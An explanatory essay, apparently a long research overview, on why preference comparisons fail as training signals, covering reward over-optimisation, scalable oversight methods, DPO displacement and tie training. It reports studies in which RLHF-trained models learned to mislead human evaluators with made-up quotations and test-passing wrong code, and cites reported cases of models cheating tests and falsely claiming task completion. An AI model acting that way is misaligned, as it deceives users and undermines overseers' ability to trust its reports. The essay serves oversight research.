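Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 80 are right, 15 are visibly wrong and 5 are wrong in a way the judge cannot see. The judge flags the 15 and the developer removes them. The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent (5 of the remaining 85 answers). The judge caught three quarters of the original errors but cannot see any of those that remain, so its estimate of the error rate falls from 15 per cent to zero.

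The effect of further training depends on how the judge rates the five remaining errors against the right answers. If they look equally good, their share stays at 5.9 per cent. But an invented explanation can be tidier than the true one. Suppose the judge prefers the wrong answers in 62 per cent of comparisons, which is a lead of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry model. The exact solution for the best policy then gives these error rates at different settings of the penalty β.

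| Penalty β | Answers that are wrong | Errors the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.9% | None |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | None |
| 0.25 | 31.6% | None |
| 0.1 | 90.3% | None |

With β at 0.25, the model makes more errors than it did before the judge flagged anything. If the wrong answers had looked worse by the same small amount, training with β at 0.1 would have almost eliminated them, even though the judge could not have identified the mistakes.

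Asking the judge to flag only much worse answers weakens this effect. A judge with a sharp threshold would flag neither right nor wrong answers, and the error rate would stay at 5.9 per cent. If the threshold is gradual and centred on a difference of 3, the judge flags one of the two answers in about one pair in ten, and 72 per cent of those flags fall on the right answer, which pushes the model towards the errors. The model may also learn to write wrong answers that look much better than the right ones, and then even a judge with a sharp threshold would flag the right ones.

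### Scores that rise while quality falls

A reward model adds its own errors because it only approximates the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing heavily for such a model's scores. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts on about 90,000 pairs of answers. They then used these smaller models to select high-scoring answers or to train a model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true scores rose at first and later fell.

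They found that simple formulas fit the true gain. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gain from picking the best of n answers = d × (α − β′ × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β′ × log d)

α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β′ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. (β′ is unrelated to the penalty β.) For example, if α is 1 and β′ is 0.2, picking the best of about 1,400 answers gives the largest possible gain, 1.25, while picking the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

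Random noise in the reward model's score need not make the true score fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, only 2 points above it in true score, because half of their lead is noise. The reward model's score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Since the true score fell in the experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different shape or that there was another kind of error.

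Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely improved on chance. The KL penalty did not raise the true score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Without known answers, it is difficult to choose when to stop or what β to use.

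Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons can help. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If comparisons are the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 of them multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. The allowed divergence should also grow with the logarithm of M, so 500 times as much data justifies only about twice as much movement away from the starting model.

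The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its verdicts. The formula fit the results well, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of the logarithm. The slow growth also appeared when the researchers added random errors that changed 33.6 per cent of the verdicts. They did not use human judges, train a policy or test errors that all point in the same direction.

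Both studies defined the judge's verdict as the truth, so the judge could not miss a mistake. When the judges are human, the reward model can mispredict their verdicts, and the verdicts themselves can be wrong. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these results. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

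### When training makes people easier to fool

The gap between the judge and the truth is harder to measure, because someone has to know the truth and hide it from the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions with known answers. They mention 2023 work by Sharma and others in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. But when those researchers tested whether the model could mislead people, they had told it to be deceptive. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether ordinary training would have a similar effect without that instruction.

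The researchers trained models with PPO on two tasks, using three different rewards. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

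| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on public comparisons of chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

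Training made the answers hardly any more correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first one. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often.

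Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, so in most cases the model never received the part it needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Even before reinforcement learning, the model answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time. With so little to go on, it could do little except guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

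These researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using step-by-step reasoning and a newer language model that could read the whole story. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. They then used the shortened stories again with the newer model. Accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the tests with people or test the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, the software cut short about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

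The original team replied that shortening texts is common practice. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real judges lack time to check long documents. Their paper mentions neither choice. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this study shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

The flawed experiment may be more relevant to hard-to-label targets than to reading questions. A model that can read the story can easily earn approval by giving the right answer and quoting the evidence. If neither the model nor the judge can find out what is true, training can reward only persuasiveness. The study is still only indirect evidence about much-worse flags, because the evaluators judged single answers and only one of the three reward models learned from ordinary comparisons.

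### Safety research that looks sound

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this worry to a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. At each stage, people and agents would combine the research into an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

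Their argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on one agent shows about a far more capable agent. On such a task, human approval of an answer doesn't indicate that the answer is correct, so training on approval leaves mistakes in place. These will mostly be mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, like the five that remained among the hundred answers. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model can tell that it is being tested.

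Combining many studies creates a further problem, because they may all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and are misleading whenever it is false, that chance rises to one in five. Agents trained in the same way on the same data are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people reviewing them. A judge could therefore examine each study separately and find nothing wrong.

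Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains systematic errors too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory convinced them otherwise. Science often recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research on very capable AI, this correction may come too late, because developers could release a dangerous system before discovering that their assessment was wrong.

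This is an argument, not a measurement. It concerns tasks on which human judgement is flawed by definition, and it leaves open how much of safety research consists of such tasks. People can still catch many current failures by checking the work. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Training against these failures could remove them or replace them with failures that are harder to notice, and no one could tell which had happened from the judge's verdicts alone.

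### Taking the judge's beliefs into account

A developer who knows what the judges wrongly believe may be able to correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. They propose treating the judges' approval as approval of what the judges thought the hand did, whereas ordinary training treats it as approval of what the hand actually did.

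They describe behaviour as a list of features, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". Each feature has a true strength and a strength the judge believes it has. If w is the value the judge puts on a feature, then

the judge's feedback = sum of (believed strength × w)

the true value = sum of (true strength × w)

Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters, the judge is 90 per cent convinced that the hand grasped the ball, and the feedback is 9. Then w is 9 / 0.9, or 10. The hand did not grasp the ball, so the feature's true strength is zero, and so is the true value. Although the verdict was mistaken, the developer has learned from it that grasping is good and that merely placing the hand in front of the ball is worth nothing.

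The method can leave some values undetermined. For example, if a judge always believes that grasping and lifting happen together, we can learn only their combined value from the feedback. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

The work is theoretical, and the main version assumes that the developer knows the features, the judge's beliefs about them and which features are really present. A developer can use a simulator to check whether the hand is touching the ball, but not to check an explanation of why the Roman Republic fell. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply a good enough description of the features and beliefs, since it need not match the judge's own concepts exactly, but they have not tested this.

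### Critics that point to the flaw

Another approach is to help the judge see the mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise answers that contained code. The critic quotes the suspect lines and explains what is wrong with them, so the judge has to check only that claim.

To train a critic, the researchers needed programs with known bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. Knowing what the critic should have found made it easier for them to tell a good critique from a bad one. Critics trained on unaltered answers performed worse.

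The trained critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data was not code. These results are from 2024, so they don't show how well current models do.

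If a critic exposed three of the five hidden errors among the hundred answers, removing those three answers would reduce the error rate from 5.9 to 2.4 per cent. But critics also report bugs that do not exist, and a judge who believes them will reject correct programs. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

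Finding more bugs may not make the judge's final verdicts more accurate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about these experiments, Leike (2024) described a test in which people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did somewhat better on average with the critic, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Judges still have to understand the criticism, and a critic that shares their false belief will not point out the error.

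### Pairs with a planted flaw

The altered programs also offer a way to get reliable comparisons without asking a judge which answer is better. If someone adds a serious flaw to an answer, the altered version is very probably worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. Leike proposes using such pairs to test whether AI supervision methods work. A developer could also flag the altered answer in each pair as much worse because of the added flaw, whether or not a judge would notice it. McAleese and colleagues used the altered answers to train critics, but did not train a policy directly on the pairs.

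Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones a judge misses. Suppose a developer plants 40 flaws, and the judge finds 30 of them along with 15 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the judge has found about three quarters of them, so there are probably about 20 in all and about 5 remain hidden. This estimate is least reliable after the training it is meant to check. Once training has removed the 15 visible errors, the judge will still find 30 of the 40 planted flaws but no real ones, and the same calculation will estimate that no hidden errors remain, although about 5 do.

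Leike says it is very important, but difficult, to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. A model trained on unnatural flaws may learn to recognise signs of editing instead of errors. In tests by McAleese and colleagues, small models struggled to tell whether someone had altered a program, but larger models did better. As a next step, Leike suggests training models to insert flaws that are as severe and as hard to notice as possible.

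Whoever plants the flaw must know that it is one. A historian who had learned from the faulty schoolbook that Carthage defeated Rome might try to spoil an answer by changing it to say that Rome won. The false version would then be labelled as the better of the pair. Planted flaws can therefore expose a mistake that the judge overlooks only if someone else recognises it.

### Letting two models argue

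In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers and the judge decides which is right. Each copy can strengthen its case by bringing up facts that its opponent would leave out. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the parts of it that they quoted. Software checked the quotations against the story.

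The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. They tested three versions, in which the judge read one consultant's arguments, read a consultant for each answer separately and averaged the results, or read both consultants' arguments together. The table gives the judge's average accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
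|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the two sides directly. Rebuttal seems to have added little, since verdicts were equally accurate in one-round debates, where neither side could reply. This is some evidence for comparing answers instead of assessing them one at a time, although the judge here compared arguments written to persuade.

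The larger difference appeared during training. After being trained to win, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. After being trained to persuade, consultants repeated themselves more, and the judge became no more accurate. The debaters' success with this judge closely matched their success with a different model as judge. The match was much weaker for consultants, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

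A debate helps only if one side defends the right answer and can show the judge evidence for it. In these experiments, one side always had the right answer, and checked quotations supplied the evidence. If both sides believed that Carthage won, neither would produce the date that refutes it. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with arguments too long or tangled to resolve. They also note that earlier experiments with debate had mixed results. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate in its present form suits safety assessments. They argue that the judge would still face difficult questions about individual pieces of evidence, and that existing methods for combining the evidence do not handle shared assumptions well.

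A developer can also train a model to make its own answers easier to check. Leike's talk describes an experiment on school mathematics in which researchers trained one model to solve problems correctly, another to pass off wrong solutions as right, and a small model to tell them apart. As training continued, people with a 45-second limit became better at spotting wrong solutions. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became worse at spotting them. Answers can therefore become harder to check even when no judge's preferences affect the reward. The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have, and the training relied on known answers.

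### Arguments that survive some wrong verdicts

Critics and debates give the judge more to look at, but some of the judge's verdicts will still be wrong. One theoretical version of debate is designed to tolerate a small share of these errors. One model, the proposer, argues that a claim is true, and a challenger tries to refute it. When the argument depends on a person's judgement, the challenger may replace that person's answer with any other, for up to a small share ε of questions. If both models play perfectly, the proposer can win only with an argument that would hold even if people were wrong about any such share of the questions.

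For example, a proposer who relied on one schoolbook to show that Carthage conquered Rome would lose as soon as the challenger overruled the judge's opinion of that book. An argument supported by coins, inscriptions and tax records would be harder to defeat, because the challenger would have to overrule the judge about each kind of evidence.

To keep the challenger within its limit, the proposal uses a frozen copy of the challenger to decide which answers to replace. Before the debate begins, the developer tries the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not replace too many answers. It is not clear how well this would work with real models, which can't think through every possible question in advance. Nobody has reported an experiment with this method.

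The guarantee also depends on the sample of questions used to measure people's errors. People may be right about 99 per cent of everyday questions, but debaters trained to win could steer debates towards the remaining 1 per cent. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this problem, but people may be wrong about far more than 1 per cent of those.

The rule can also defeat true claims. If only one question in 10,000 concerns Carthage and ε is 1 per cent, the challenger can overrule everything the judge says about Carthage without reaching its limit. Any argument about Carthage that depends on human judgement would then fail, however good it was. A lower ε would protect such arguments, but the rule would then tolerate fewer mistakes.

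It is also unclear how a developer could find out how often people are wrong when nobody has the correct answers. For some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, the developer might raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the process can tolerate, but the judges might still be wrong more often than that.

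## What can a comparison never tell the model?

Suppose the judge is a historian who knows the period and never overlooks an error. The model has written two answers to the Roman question, one in which Carthage conquers Rome in 44 BC and one in which it does so in 43 BC. The historian correctly reports that neither is much worse than the other, so the pair stays unranked and the developer has nothing to train on, even though both answers are absurd.

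### Two bad answers, or a good one beside a better one

Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question are clearly wrong, and the wrong ones are all about equally bad. A pair of answers produces a flag only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if the software draws the two at random.

| Answers that are wrong | Pairs with one wrong answer | Pairs with two wrong answers |
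|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 32% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | almost none |

The judge raises as many flags when the model is wrong 80 per cent of the time as when it is wrong 20 per cent. If a question never produces a flag, the model may always answer it well or always answer it badly, and there is no way to tell which from the flags alone.

A rater can also flag an acceptable answer. If answer A, a sound sentence about armies loyal to their generals, appears beside a superb page that also covers poverty and constitutional custom, the historian may fairly call A much worse. That does no harm if the developer wants superb pages. But a developer who uses flags to collect unacceptable answers would wrongly throw A out, because comparisons measure only relative quality, which is also why the comparison scores have no zero point.

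Letting the judge call two answers equal only partly solves this problem. A tie between the two Carthaginian stories keeps their scores level, so training won't favour the longer one by accident, but it doesn't lower either score. To lower a score, the developer has to ask a second question, such as whether either answer is unacceptable. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators had a similar option. The second question reintroduces absolute judgement and its shifting standards, but the judge has to apply only one threshold and can justify a rejection by naming a single flaw. The developer can then pair each rejected answer with an acceptable one from another source.

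A rubric makes the absolute check explicit. If one criterion is that the answer must not say that Carthage outlived the Republic, both stories fail it, whatever they are compared with. A failed criterion also identifies the fault. But someone has to think of each fault beforehand. A rubric that checks dates and names would pass an answer with correct facts but a circular argument, while a historian comparing it with A would probably notice the circularity. The two methods therefore complement each other, because a comparison can reveal some faults that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

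### Rare failures

The last row of the table matters most for severe failures. If one answer in 10,000 gives dangerous advice, about one random pair in 5,000 contains exactly one such answer. A judge who looks at 5,000 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing such a pair. Collecting 100 flags would take about 500,000 pairs, which is over 33,000 hours of work at four minutes a pair. At that rate of failure, a model that answers a million questions a day would give dangerous advice 100 times a day.

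Reading answers one at a time would be no better, since the judge would still see one failure per 10,000 answers. The remedy is to screen for dangerous answers instead of drawing answers at random. Suppose an automatic screen that takes little compute picks out half of the dangerous answers and 1 per cent of the others. From a million answers, it selects 50 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one selected answer in 200 is dangerous. If the developer pairs each selected answer with an ordinary answer to the same question, the judge flags about one pair in 200, 25 times as often as before.

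The other 50 dangerous answers never reach the judge. Training may reduce them too if they resemble the ones the screen caught, but if the screen missed them because they are different in kind, the data contains nothing to discourage them. Developers can also write questions designed to provoke failures, or plant flaws in good answers, but these methods find only the failures someone thought to look for. The resulting flags don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the developer deliberately made failures more common in the sample.

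Ordinary comparisons also become less useful as a model's answers grow alike. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that if all the candidate answers to a question are nearly identical, comparing them reveals little about how the model should change, however many comparisons a developer collects. Its theory therefore assumes that each question has at least two sufficiently different answers. A developer could get such answers by sampling from older or weaker models.

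### Many qualities in one verdict

An annotator may flag an answer because it is false, rude, unreadable or dangerous, and the record looks the same in each case. Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into a single number, including honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

Even one careful judge can have preferences that no single number fits. Suppose three answers rank as follows on three qualities.

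| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Second answer | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Third answer | Middle | Worst | Best |

When three answers are each best at a different quality, a judge who favours whichever answer wins on more qualities can prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, which hides their different strengths. A game between two copies of a model handles the cycle by giving each answer some of the time, but it doesn't recover the reasons for the judge's preferences either. If the developer records a separate verdict for each quality, the trade-off stays visible, although someone must still decide how much each quality counts.

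The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that one number per option can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as never being circular. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can become circular when the choices are complicated.

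Verdicts from several judges are also hard to combine. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. A developer who pools verdicts therefore has to choose which condition to give up, and one who fits a single reward model to everyone's verdicts makes that choice implicitly. Lambert co-wrote a 2024 paper arguing that social choice theory, which studies such rules, should guide how developers combine feedback from people who disagree.

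When judges flag only much worse answers, a few of them can decide the result. Suppose 20 people compare two answers about taking two medicines together. Eighteen slightly prefer the first because it is clearer, but two are pharmacists who know that its dose is dangerous. Ordinary comparisons favour the dangerous answer by 18 to 2, a lead of 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. With flags, the 18 would leave the pair unranked, and the pharmacists' verdicts would be the only ones recorded. In the same way, two cranks could decide against an answer that everyone else found fine. A short written reason with each flag would let the developer tell pharmacists from cranks, whereas a majority vote on whether to raise a flag would discard the flags from both.

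### When both answers become less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both answers can become less likely. Lowering the rejected answer's probability is the easier way to widen the gap. If the preferred answer has a probability of 10 per cent, raising it to 100 per cent would widen the gap by only 2.3 on the logarithmic scale that DPO uses, whereas lowering the rejected answer's probability can widen it without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero satisfies the objective whatever happens to the preferred answer.

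The lost probability goes to other answers, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training models on a single question with one-word answers, after teaching them to give the preferred word. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

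| Model | Training pair | Preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

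When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as a lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and similar words have similar lists. In a small example, "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1), where the first number stands roughly for agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference between them, which is (1, 1). The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two words share. Each word's raw score then changes in proportion to how well its list matches that direction, which is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 85, 5 and 10 per cent, one step of size 0.5 changes them to 53, 1 and 46. The loss has improved, because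 "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now says "Yes" almost half the time.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They had models write two answers to each unsafe request, then used DPO to teach the models to prefer refusals. In every pair that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, the refusal was the preferred answer. But for more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were already refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, Llama 3's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Google's Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

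They could predict which pairs would cause the trouble. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes while processing the preferred and the rejected answer. Their similarity score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − |h⁺|²

and pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred answer's probability more. Counting how much wording the answers shared did not predict the effect. When the researchers adjusted the score for length and trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, the models no longer lost their refusals. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

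One of the better arguments for much-worse flags is that a judge looking for large differences would leave most pairs of two refusals unranked, since these pairs tended to have high similarity scores. The score is an imperfect guide to what the judge would flag, because it measures similarity inside the model rather than the difference in quality between the answers.

Later work changes the training method instead of the data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the standard penalty uses the function t log t, which is lowest when t is about 0.37. The DPO loss is also consistent with a version of the objective that penalises only the answers in the training pairs. If some answer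 outside the pairs earns a higher reward, the paired answers keep at most 37 per cent of their old probability in the best solution to that version. Their replacement, ½(log t)², is lowest when the probability is unchanged (t = 1). They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance when training Llama 3 on summaries of Reddit posts.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push against a rejected answer once it is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the loss by

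g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the typical probability of the answer's tokens. At s = 0.20, g is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At s = 0.02, g is 0.02 and the push nearly stops. The table gives average changes in log-probability for a model with 410 million parameters.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
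| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. Ordinary DPO had the widest gap of the three methods and did the most damage to everything else, so the gap is a poor measure of success. The gate worked, but Cal-DPO, an existing method that steers scores towards a fixed target, did nearly as well without it. The detailed comparison used one very small model.

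### Features that accompany better answers

Suppose the judge cares only about accuracy and every verdict is correct, but the better answers also tend to be longer. The pairs do not show that length is irrelevant. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple model that training will generally give weight to such a feature, and that more data of the same kind will not remove that weight.

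With one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the calculation is short. Scale both so that the differences between winners and losers have a mean square of 1. Let a be the average difference in accuracy, l the average difference in length, and c the average product of the two differences. While the scores stay small, the weight that training gives to length is proportional to

(l − c × a) / (1 − c²)

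When a is 0.8, l is 0.6 and c is 0.5, the weight on length is 0.27 and the weight on accuracy is 0.67, in the same units. A larger sample would make the estimates of these averages more precise but would not change the averages themselves.

The weight on irrelevant features does no harm until those features stop accompanying the better option. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs in which irrelevant features accompanied the better option, then tested it on pairs in which they accompanied the worse one. It chose correctly only about a quarter of the time, and increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 made no difference. The features in that test were artificial, but *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* names long-windedness, an agreeable tone and flattery as features that real reward models exploit.

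Much-worse flags could aggravate the problem, because the close pairs that they leave out include many in which the longer answer is no better.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random, or includes the pair twice with each answer winning once, and then trains as usual.

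Random labels on ties push against any feature that separates the two answers. Suppose the model scores the longer answer 3 points higher. A label favoring the longer answer pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.047, because the model already gave that label a probability of 0.953, while a label favoring the shorter answer pushes them together with a strength of 0.953. Over many ties, the longer answer's advantage shrinks to zero and the pushes then balance. Accuracy keeps its weight because the answers in a tie don't differ in accuracy. In the example above, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties with a mean squared length difference of 5, the weight on length drops from 0.27 to 0.08 and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.76.

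Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 1 billion parameters that recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees almost perfectly tracked quality. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) report the following accuracies in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, including those for a version with ties in which the irrelevant details differed little.

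| Training data | Details still track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details track the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties, small differences in detail | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, large differences in detail | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the ordinary pairs and made up 30 per cent of the training set. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because both kinds of tie added the same amount of data and one helped more. Thornley and colleagues also argue that ties have an advantage over pairs built to break a particular pattern, such as a short accurate answer beside a long inaccurate one. A developer can build such pairs only for features that someone has identified, while a varied set of ties also works against features nobody has noticed.

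An unranked pair is not necessarily a tie, although ties seem a natural addition to much-worse flags. Thornley and colleagues say near-ties are enough, but if the gap is just below "much worse", random labels would weaken whatever makes the better answer better. The judge would therefore have to answer a separate question about whether the two answers are roughly equal. That is still easier than deciding which of two close answers is better, and Thornley and colleagues warn that irrelevant features are especially likely to sway such close decisions.

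The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) pick the ties on which a model trained without them shows the strongest unjustified preference. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a reversed hotel test was 92.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the chosen ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones. The researchers made these ties by changing details they knew to be irrelevant. They leave open how to make reliable ties from ordinary answers and how many to use.

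Ties can also do damage. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to plain DPO made a Chinese-to-English translation model worse. The gap between good and bad translations grew much less than without them. Ties also depend on how well the judge can tell whether two answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader suggested that developers could at best collect answers that look equally good after a lot of effort. The reply agreed that training on such ties cannot take a model beyond what careful inspection reveals, though it can stop the model from favouring answers that look good only at a glance.

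### How far a lesson spreads

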